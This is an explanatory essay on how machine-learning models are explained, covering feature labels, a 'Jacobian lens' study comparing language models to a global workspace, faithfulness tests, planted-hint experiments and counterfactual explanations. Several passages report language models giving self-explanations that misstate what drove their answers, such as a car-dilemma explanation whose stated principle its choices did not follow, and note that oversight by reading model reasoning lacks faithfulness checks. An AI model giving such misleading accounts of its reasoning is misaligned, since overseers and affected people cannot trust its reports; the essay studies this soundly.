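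They traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and insults. The ten encyclopedia sentences that activate it most might all contain dates, so a researcher would call it a date neuron. If she used a collection of novels instead, she might call it an insult neuron. Neither set of examples would give her a reason to doubt the name.

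BERT is very small by current standards, and researchers now more often have a language model label "features", which are patterns of activity across many neurons. The problem with top examples remains, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature often fail to capture how the feature affects the model's output. They got better descriptions by considering both the inputs and the effect on the output. A label like "dog detector" can therefore misdescribe a feature's role even when it correctly describes what activates the feature.

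Saying that a model "knows" a passage is in the past tense can describe two different cases, as an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows. They gave a model the same passage with different questions. When they asked it to predict the next word, it chose one in the correct tense, but "past" did not appear among the words their method found in its activity. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model was reading. The model used the tense in both cases, but only in the second did it seem to have the name of the tense ready to report.

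### Comparing a language model to a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues also offer a more ambitious analogy, and they tested many parts of it. They compare some of a language model's internal activity to the "global workspace" in a theory of how people become conscious of information. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that other processors can read. The workspace is small, so information has to compete for a place.

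The base of this analogy is hardly more familiar than its target, and scientists still disagree about the theory. Bridgman would have seen little value in it as an explanation. The analogy's advantage is that the theory lists fairly definite relations, which researchers can look for in a network.

To look for them, the team developed the Jacobian lens, the method behind the "orange" and "seven" examples. At each position in a text, a model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The lens measures how a small change to this list in one layer would change the list in the final layer, at the same position or a later one. It averages this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts:

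$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Multiplying it by the matrix $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into scores for words, ranks the words that this activity tends to make the model say. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to mention something from whatever the model is doing with it in one prompt. Each word has its own direction in the space of possible activity, and the team uses "J-space" to mean the activity that one can build from a few of these directions.

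| Feature of the workspace in the theory | What the team found in the model |
|---|---|
| People can report what is in it | Swapping one concept for another changes the model's report |
| People can hold something in it on purpose | Instructions can bring a concept in, but telling the model to ignore a concept only partly keeps it out |
| Deliberate reasoning depends on it | Without the J-space, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning |
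| Many processes can use its contents | Its directions connect with more of the model's weights than other directions do |
| It holds little at a time | About 25 words are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activity |
| Separate processors feed it | No obvious counterpart |
| It sends information back through loops | Information only moves forward through the layers |
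| Information enters in a sudden "ignition" | Some competition, but it is unclear whether it works the same way |

For the first row, the team asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which made up 6–7% of the representation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

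This is a large difference, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection with speech was to be expected. They built the lens to find activity that makes the model say things, so changing that activity should change what it says. The result for reasoning is more informative about the analogy, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that the same activity also matters for silent reasoning.

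The evidence that the model can hold a concept on purpose is weaker. Without any instruction, the concept almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore it made it appear sometimes, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. But mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so the apparent control may partly be an effect of reading the word. The past-tense experiment is better evidence because its question never named the answer.

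The analogy also led to a prediction about training. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak, then changing what it would say might change how it acts. The team trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, although the team had not trained this directly. Words such as "honest" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. If the training had improved the model's behaviour in some other way, removing these words should have mattered much less.

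An analogy needs checking by people who know the familiar subject as well as by people who know the unfamiliar one. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a response by Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace model. They describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which Anthropic's report changed partly because of their questions. Anthropic invited them, and their theory inspired much of the work, so researchers who favour other theories of consciousness may well interpret the similarities differently.

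The comparison can also easily lead readers to suppose that Claude has experiences, because it draws on their own. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, opens by describing how an image might pop into the reader's mind while the brain controls breathing unnoticed. None of the tests in the table checks whether Claude experiences anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether it does.

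The individual words that the lens finds need the same care. In some safety tests, "panic" appeared in the J-space although the model wrote nothing of the kind. By the lens's definition, this means the activity tends to make the model say "panic". The word might appear because the model is in a state that works like panic in a person, or because it is keeping track of somebody else's panic, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

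## Whether the explanation is true of the model

A label such as "panic" may fit the words a network tends to produce and still misdescribe what the network is doing, and other kinds of explanation can fail in the same way. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, and "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers working on explanations of language software often confuse the two or don't say which one they tested.

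### Convincing and true

An explanation of the husky classifier could easily be true or convincing without being both. Suppose a picture highlights the dog's ears and muzzle to explain the answer "wolf". Most people would accept this explanation because they tell wolves from huskies largely by those features, but it is false because the classifier ignored the animal. A picture that highlights the pale strip at the bottom is close to the truth, but a person who believes the classifier is good at recognising wolves may well conclude that the explanation method is broken.

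Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, she may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

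Asking people how good an explanation looks therefore doesn't measure its faithfulness, and neither does comparing it with one that a person wrote. If volunteers marked the parts of each photograph that show whether the animal is a wolf, they would mark the animal, so the false explanation of the husky classifier would score higher than the true one.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging whether an explanation is true of the model by how well people perform with it. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model at the right times and make better decisions, even though the highlighting misrepresented what the model had used.

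Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will usually be wrong for some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, the explanation "It looks for snow" is probably more faithful to the husky classifier on photographs of snow and dark grass than on photographs of pale sand.

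### The same answer by a different route

An explanation can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the model produced it. The bank's model, for example, combines an applicant's 3 points for income with her 4 points for savings to give a total of 10. One explanation is that it doubles the income points to get 6 and then adds the savings points. Another is that it adds the income and savings points to get 7 and then adds the income points again. Both explanations give the same total for every possible applicant, so inputs and outputs alone can't show which is true. Someone who can look inside the model only has to check whether the intermediate result is 6 or 7.

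Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. More exactly, suppose an explanation $E$ implies that layer $i$ of a model $M$ should contain the values $s_i$, and the layer really contains $x_i$. Then $E$ is explanatorily faithful to $M$, over some range of inputs, to the extent that $s_i$ is close to $x_i$ at every layer.

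This definition rightly requires an explanation to match the numbers in the model's layers, but few explanations are detailed enough for it to apply. "It looks for snow", for example, doesn't specify the numbers in any layer. An exact copy of the network matches all of them but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such a copy by requiring a good explanation to compress the model's behaviour in a way that helps people understand it. A zip file would also fail this requirement, because its compression doesn't help anyone understand the model.

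Many tests of faithfulness check only outputs. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, these tests often rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two accounts of the bank's model show that this assumption is false in general. A test of outputs can therefore refute an explanation that predicts the wrong outputs, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong about the model's steps.

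### Deleting part of the input

A feature attribution makes a claim that anyone who can run the model can test. If the highlighted part of a photograph mattered most, the output should change a lot when we delete that part, and very little when we delete everything else. Jacovi and Goldberg mention two scores that express this. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its answer for the input $x$, and $r$ is the highlighted part, then

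$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r\text{ alone})$$

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the highlighted part alone is nearly enough to produce the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the husky classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a wolf. The probability falls to 0.30 with the background removed and to 0.85 with only the background kept. These three probabilities are enough to score both the explanation that highlights the background and the one that highlights the dog, because removing the dog is the same as keeping only the background.

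| Highlighted part | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

The background wins on both scores, and nobody's opinion about wolves had any influence on the result.

However, "removing" the background from a photograph means painting it some colour. This classifier responds to pale backgrounds, so if we paint the background white, the probability may stay at 0.90, which gives a comprehensiveness of zero and suggests that the background didn't matter. If we paint it grey instead, a drop to 0.30 may only show that the classifier behaves unpredictably with unfamiliar pictures, because it never saw a dog on a flat grey field during training. LIME also greys out patches to produce its explanations, so a deletion test that uses grey may repeat LIME's mistakes and appear to confirm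 them.

Deletion can also miss parts of the input that matter. Suppose the classifier answers "wolf" if either the left or the right bottom corner is pale, and in this photograph both are. Darkening either corner alone doesn't change the answer, so each gets a score of zero, although the two together decide the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is often untrue of a neural network.

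Editing text or data causes similar difficulties. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises tests that insert random words, because the resulting text is unlike what a model would normally receive. When the researchers applied one earlier method of editing inputs to the records of breast cancer patients, the edited records were medically inconsistent. They recommend comparing real records that differ only slightly, which avoids impossible patients but requires a large collection of records.

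Tests can disagree because each has its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models, and describes how to validate the tests themselves as an open problem. A deletion score is most useful when it stays about the same across several ways of deleting.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

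Language models write fluently, so their self-explanations are usually plausible. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that these explanations can't be faithful. A model produces an explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one word after another. Sarkar says the model has no access to information about how it reached the answer, such as which weights or activity were involved, so it can only write something that resembles an explanation. He thinks this is true even if the user requests the answer and the explanation in the same prompt.

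Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own outputs "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that it was in legal databases. Although he had asked whether an answer was true, not why the model gave it, he made the mistake Sarkar worries about, which is treating a second output as an inspection of the first.

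The claim that a model has no access to its own processing seems too strong. When a current language model explains an answer it has just given, it can compute each new word using its internal results from earlier words as well as the words themselves. In the experiment where Claude thought of a sport, replacing "soccer" with "rugby" in its internal activity also changed its report, so some reports depend on what happens inside the model. Sarkar is still right that nothing guarantees this for any particular explanation.

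The model can't observe the random draw that produced the improbable "no" about subletting, because the draw took place outside the network. If the user asks for a reason, the model can still build a good argument from the contract, and it would presumably have defended "yes" just as fluently.

A model can also be wrong about why its own suggestions work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models try to improve computer programs and the settings used to train other models. In the task where the models could observe little of what determined the result, they often succeeded but gave the wrong cause. In the other task, they often identified the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The balance between success and correct explanation shifted by 61 percentage points between the tasks, with large uncertainty (95% interval 33 to 91).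 The explanations were about computers, not the model's own reasoning, but they were equally coherent in both tasks, so readers could not use coherence to tell which to believe.

### Planted hints

One way to catch an unfaithful self-explanation is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
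2. Ask them again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours B.
3. Pick out the questions on which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Count how many of the explanations for these answers mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used misleading prompts to test now-outdated models' explanations of their own outputs. In such a test, the experimenter knows part of the true explanation beforehand, as did the researchers who deliberately chose wolf photographs with snow in them.

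Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, and *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises tests of faithfulness for ignoring this. An experimenter therefore needs to repeat the questions without hints as well, to find out how often the model changes its answer anyway. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those 50 explanations, a rate of 40%. If it would have switched to the same answer on 10 of the 50 without any hint, the hint caused only 40 switches. The rate is then 50%, assuming that all 20 mentions belong to those 40.

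The result is also easy to overinterpret, because the hint is only one influence on the answer, and an artificial one. A model that mentions it may still be wrong about everything else that influenced its answer. If the model leaves it out, we still don't know how faithful its explanations are when nobody is trying to mislead it.

The test becomes less informative as models improve. A model that ignores misleading hints may change its answer on only two questions out of 200, and two explanations are too few to estimate anything. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the "vanishing signal problem". It quotes Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says, "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The lack of such evaluations matters for safety because some proposals for overseeing AI systems depend on people or other models reading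 a system's written reasoning.

### Predicting a model from its own account

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. A faithful explanation should help, and this benefit doesn't disappear as models improve.

The researchers tested 18 models on seven sets of yes-or-no questions, most of them based on real records. A typical question describes a patient's age, symptoms and test results and asks whether he has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. Other language models then predict the first model's answer for a second patient from the same records, who differs in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The differences are kept small because otherwise the reader would need to know too much about the model's other beliefs. For example, if a model explains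 that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, the reader still can't tell whether it believes a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. If $A_0$ is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

If the explanation raises their accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it has achieved 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

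All 18 models' explanations helped. The improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11% to 36.5% of the maximum possible improvement. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Larger models gave better explanations in two families of open models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

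A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This knowledge may be modest. A model that gives a lot of weight to age when it judges heart disease will probably also mention age when asked what matters. That would help a reader predict its next diagnosis even if the model had no record of how it reached the last one. So Sarkar could be right that models don't observe their own processing but wrong to conclude that their explanations don't help us understand them.

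The explanations sometimes misled readers. All five readers made a wrong prediction for about 6–8% of the leading models' explanations, and for 15% of the smallest model's. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that because the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

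Most of the failures don't fit the pattern this suggests, in which the models preferred to save women and gave a more respectable reason. In questions about people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the second person had a different level of education, and 1.25 times as common when he had a different occupation. A difference in sex, race or age had no such effect. The researchers conclude that the models mostly struggled to express how they weighed the most relevant facts, which may well be true of the average explanation but doesn't excuse the one about the car.

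These results come from short, structured questions, and the readers were language models, not people. They still justify limited trust in self-explanations. A bank could reasonably use them to get a first idea of how its model treats applicants. But it shouldn't send one to a refused applicant as the reason for her refusal, because it can't tell from the wording whether that explanation is misleading.

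### Rationalization or idealization

Critics make a similar complaint about surrogate models. A surrogate calculates something different from the black box and sometimes gives a different answer, so it does not show how the black box reached its output. The critics say it offers a mere rationalization, which leaves people thinking they understand the black box better than they do.

Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who writes that such explanations "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, so nobody would need the original. She prefers models that people can read in the first place. Páez mentions lists of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which did about as well as one standard black-box method and not much worse than some others. If a short list of rules makes the decision, those rules are also the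 explanation, so it can't misrepresent the model.

Using an inherently interpretable model is good advice where it works, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that someone still has to check whether the model is inherently interpretable. For example, researchers treated attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation of its output until later studies cast doubt on this.

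Rudin's argument doesn't apply to every short explanation, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "The classifier answered 'wolf' because the background was pale" omits nearly everything about the network but could still be true. Her argument is stronger against surrogates such as LIME's, which do misrepresent the network.

Defenders of surrogates reply that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law,

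$$PV=nRT,$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a gas to the amount of it, $n$, with a constant $R$. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. This is false of every real gas, but a student who learns the law understands gases better than before. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. They make a theory simple enough to reason with. Setting the attraction between molecules to zero also indicates that it makes little difference in ordinary conditions. And an idealization can separate one pattern from many others that would obscure it.

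LIME's linear models have similar advantages. They are short enough to read, and the greyed-out patches show which parts of the photograph made little difference. Because LIME considers only small changes to the input, it focuses on changes that a loan applicant, for example, could realistically make. LIME's models work differently from the network and don't always agree with it, but this isn't a decisive objection if the gas law can provide understanding despite being false.

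This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the comparison is too favorable to LIME. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, by how much, and how to correct it with a more complicated equation. We don't know these things about a LIME explanation of one refused loan. We have to test it on similar applicants before we can say whether it is an idealization or a mistake.

### Which simplifications are harmless

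Whether a simplification does harm depends on what people want to use the explanation for. Suppose the bank's model doubles the points for income, adds the points for savings, and approves anyone who reaches 12. It also subtracts 5 points from applicants under 25. A 40-year-old with 3 points for income and 4 for savings gets 10, 2 points short. She can correctly answer any question about how to get the loan from an explanation that omits the age rule, because that rule will never apply to her.

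A 24-year-old with 4 points for income and 6 for savings would have 14 points, but the age rule reduces them to 9. A surrogate fitted only to applicants of about her age would give the formula that twice the income plus the savings must reach 17, which leaves her 3 points short. This formula is correct for everyone under 25, and it is enough if she only wants to know how much more to save. But it doesn't show that the age rule lowered her score, which she needs to know to judge whether the bank treated her fairly.

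Páez holds that a scientific explanation must be true, and surrogates always misrepresent the model to some extent. But he thinks it hardly matters whether we call them explanations, as long as they help people understand the model. A surrogate can provide understanding if it is "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and if it shows well enough how the factors depend on one another. He thinks a scientist may need a detailed map of the causes, while other people may manage with a small decision tree. The purpose matters as well as the person, since the same surrogate is true enough for the 24-year-old's savings plan but not for her complaint.

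Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* defends simple explanations more strongly. He is concerned with whether a decision was justified, and he points out that we judge human decisions without knowing much about the process behind them. If a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the councillors, and they don't ask what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that an explanation of a model is often good enough if it is similarly brief and lets people predict the model's outputs much better than chance. Once we know that the husky classifier relies on snow, for example, we can reject that as a justification for its outputs without knowing anything about its layers.

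A brief explanation can sometimes predict a complicated system surprisingly well. Zerilli cites a tool for assessing the risk that offenders pose, which used 137 variables. Researchers could predict its assessments from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions. (As far as anyone knows, the tool was not a neural network.)

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need to know more. Engineers have to understand a model's workings to repair it. Even a true explanation may not be enough to judge a decision if the reason it gives is baffling. One model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. A hospital that didn't know this might send these patients home.

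Part of Zerilli's defence does not extend to language models. He assumes that a machine-learning system is too simple to have ulterior motives, so we can take its reasons at face value. This is reasonable for the risk assessment tools he discusses, where researchers infer the reasons from the tools' behaviour. A language model generates its own explanations, and the example of the car shows that an explanation can give one principle while the model's output follows another. We therefore cannot assume good faith, whether or not we call this mismatch a motive.

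Zerilli also discusses a harder case, in which a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age. Both are correlated with race, but the model doesn't use race itself. He says an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It would help someone who wanted to know whether one group gets higher scores than another. But a person who believed it might try to make the model fairer by deleting race from the inputs, and no score would change because race was never an input.

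## Whether the explanation says what would have happened otherwise

An explanation that cites race may predict a model's scores well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed only an applicant's race. The philosopher Jim Woodward bases a general account of explanation on such changes. He thinks we explain an outcome by showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different.

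### Woodward's account

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, starts from a textbook calculation of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire:

$$E=\frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

$E$ is the strength of the field, $\lambda$ the charge on each unit of length, $r$ the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ a constant. The calculation deduces the field from a law of nature, as Hempel required. But Woodward thinks it explains the field because anyone who has it can work out what the field would have been in other circumstances. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. With the same law, they could calculate the field around a wire bent into a circle. The field would be the same whether the wire was copper or iron, so the metal doesn't belong in the explanation.

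Not every true statement about what would have happened is explanatory. A barometer usually falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, so in one sense there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen. Woodward excludes such cases by counting only changes that come from an intervention. To find out whether $X$ explains $Y$, an ideal intervention has to meet roughly these conditions:

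1. The change in $X$ is entirely due to the intervention.
2. The intervention affects $Y$ only through $X$, if at all.
3. The intervention is not correlated with any other causes of $Y$.

Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand changes the reading in this way, and no storm follows.

This also shows why the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. A taller pole casts a longer shadow, but if we shorten the shadow by shining a lamp on its end, the pole's height doesn't change. Sawing a piece off the pole would also shorten the shadow, but it would change the pole's height directly, not through the shadow. Similarly, the man on birth-control pills would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

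Woodward admits that his definition of an intervention already uses the idea of a cause, so it can't define causes in non-causal terms. He denies that this makes the test circular in practice. To test whether barometers cause storms, we need to know how the barometer's needle was moved and what else causes storms, but we don't need to know already whether barometers do.

Black-box models are unusually easy to test in this way because an engineer can change one input and leave the others alone. In the earlier example, the credit agency flags everyone who misses a payment, so scoring the evidence could not show whether the bank's model used the payment or the flag. An engineer can remove the flag from an applicant's record, keep the missed payment, and run the model again. If the model uses only payments, it will still refuse the loan.

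On Woodward's account, an explanation needs a generalization that is "invariant", meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on the things it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails this test, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. The rule that a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched passes, although it stops holding once the spring breaks. "The classifier answers 'wolf' when the bottom of the picture is pale" also passes. It is true of only one classifier and probably only for some kinds of picture, but within that range it correctly describes what a change of background would do. Páez may be right that no list of weights is a law, but on Woodward's account an explanation of a network doesn't need a law of nature.

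A cause may also change only the probability of an outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes. This helps explain the improbable "no" about subletting. Deleting the clause about the landlord's consent might lower the chance of a "no" from 3% to 1%, while a different random seed would probably have changed the printed word. An explanation that gives both facts accounts for the answer without implying that the contract made it inevitable.

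The philosophers Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that Woodward's account seems to favour the most detailed explanation, because more detail always lets us answer more questions about what would have happened. Someone with a computer and all of a network's weights can find the network's output for any input, so she can answer more such questions than someone who knows about pale backgrounds. If this made her explanation better, Woodward's account would favour a calculation that nobody understands. Woodward has replied that a coarse description can make finer ones irrelevant. For example, once we know a gas's temperature and pressure, knowing where each molecule is adds almost nothing to our predictions of the gas's overall behaviour.

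### What makes one explanation deeper than another

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies Woodward's account to machine learning. Let $b$ be the black box and $X_1$ the input whose output we want to explain. A rule $G$ explains that output if

$$G(X_1)\approx b(X_1)$$

and there is at least one other input $X_2$ for which

$$G(X_2)\approx b(X_2)\quad\text{and}\quad b(X_2)\neq b(X_1).$$

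The sign $\approx$ means "equal to within some chosen error". So the rule has to be correct for the actual case and for at least one case where the model gives a different output.

This is easy to satisfy, and Buijsman adds criteria for a deeper explanation. One is that its terms should be abstract. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was red" is better than "because the card was scarlet", since it is also right about crimson cards. But terms can be too abstract. Suppose "stimulating" means red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the brain. "It pecked because the card was stimulating" would then cover every case in which the pigeon pecks, but it brings in food and tickling, which had nothing to do with this peck. Buijsman therefore also wants the terms to be specific, and prefers the more abstract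 of two explanations only when they are equally specific.

For the husky classifier, "The bottom of the picture was pale" is a more abstract explanation than "There was snow", because it also covers pale things other than snow. It therefore lets a reader correctly predict the classifier's label for a husky on white sand. "The picture had features that the classifier associates with wolves" is even more abstract, but it would not help anyone predict the next label.

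Buijsman's remaining criteria are accuracy and breadth, and he thinks an explanation is broader if it applies to several models. One image classifier recognised a fish called a tench partly by the fingers in the picture, because anglers like to pose with their catch. One explanation is that fingers and tench went together in the training data, so relying on fingers was an easy way to improve accuracy. Buijsman counts it in this explanation's favour that it also works for a hiring system that learned to reject women who applied for engineering jobs.

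The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Woodward's own view, which is different. Newton's law of gravity explains a falling stone more deeply than Galileo's rule that its speed grows in proportion to time, because Newton's law also shows how the fall would change on a heavier planet. Joining Galileo's rule to Boyle's law of gases covers more things than either does alone, but it adds nothing new about stones. Similarly, if biologists have explained how a circuit of nerve cells works in one animal, finding the circuit in other animals doesn't improve the explanation.

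Woodward seems to be right about this. The explanation of the tench classifier is good because it shows that training on pictures of tench without fingers would have produced a different classifier. It would be just as good if no hiring system had ever made a similar mistake. It explains why training produced the pattern, but someone who wants to know why this photograph got the label "tench" still has to learn that the photograph contains fingers.

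By Buijsman's definition, some popular methods don't give full explanations. A heat map, for example, shows which parts of a photograph mattered, but not how the label would change if they looked different. He still considers heat maps useful, since somebody who sees the fingers highlighted knows at once that something is wrong. His criteria can also conflict. He thinks a small decision tree may explain more than a larger, somewhat more accurate one, but he doesn't say how much accuracy is worth giving up.

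### Why this output and not that one

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative, even if they don't mention the alternative. This is one of the main findings of *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the thing that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

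The foil makes questions easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to answer that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. Explaining the label "spider" without a foil would require going through all the other features too.

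The right answer also depends on the foil. Suppose Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. The heat explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

A refused loan shows how much difference this makes. In the earlier example, the bank's model doubled a 40-year-old's 3 points for income and added her 4 for savings, which made 10 when she needed 12. She might want to know any of these things:

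- Why did the bank refuse her instead of approving her? She was 2 points short.
- Why did it approve her colleague, who earns the same? The colleague has 6 points for savings.
- Why did it approve her last year? She had 4 points for income then, and the same savings.

Each of these answers is true, but none would satisfy someone who had asked one of the other questions. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) call a comparison with a real case, such as the colleague's, "bifactual" and a comparison with an imagined one "counterfactual". A real case is certain to be possible, but it often differs from the case being explained in several ways. If the colleague were also better paid, the comparison would not show whether her savings had led to the different result.

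Many tools don't let the user choose a foil. According to Buijsman, LIME and SHAP often implicitly compare an output with the model's average output. The applicant would learn why her score differs from the average applicant's, but she wanted to know why it is below 12.

Some philosophers deny that every question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but that they may also be curious about the whole chain of causes behind a plain fact. This seems right, since a loan applicant nearly always has a particular alternative in mind, while a researcher who asks how a language model adds two numbers may not.

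### Counterfactual explanations of one refusal

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a changed version of her application that the model would have approved. There are usually a great many such versions, so the method looks for the one closest to the original. If $x$ is her application, $h(x)$ the model's decision and $P$ the set of plausible applications, it chooses

$$x^{*}=\underset{x'\in P,\; h(x')\neq h(x)}{\arg\min}\; d(x,x'),$$

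where $d$ measures how different two applications are. Somebody has to choose $d$, and this choice can determine the explanation. Suppose that one income point stands for £4,000 a year and one savings point for £1,000. The 40-year-old needs 2 more points in total.

| Change | New score | Size in points | Size in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 | 1 | 4,000 |
| More savings | 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 | 2 | 2,000 |

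If $d$ counts points, the bank will tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan, and if it counts pounds, that more savings would have. Both explanations are true, but neither measure accounts for which change would be easier for her. A bank that wanted to sell savings accounts could choose to count pounds and still give a true explanation.

She also can't learn from a single counterfactual how the model uses the factors involved. If she hears only that £4,000 more income would have been enough, she can't tell whether £2,000 more income and £1,000 more savings would also have been enough. Buijsman discusses a method that produces a rule along with its counterfactuals. Under the rule, a young clerk with no car and an income of 800 gets no loan, and under a counterfactual he would get one with an income above 900, but neither shows what happens at 850.

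Buijsman concludes that a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a reasonable generalization. If a baseball breaks a window, we can understand why a slower ball would not have broken it, because we know that glass breaks when something hits it hard enough. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been far heavier, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but this doesn't help anyone who doesn't know the physics. Buijsman cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better at identifying the relevant factor than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at this, though not at predicting what the system would do.

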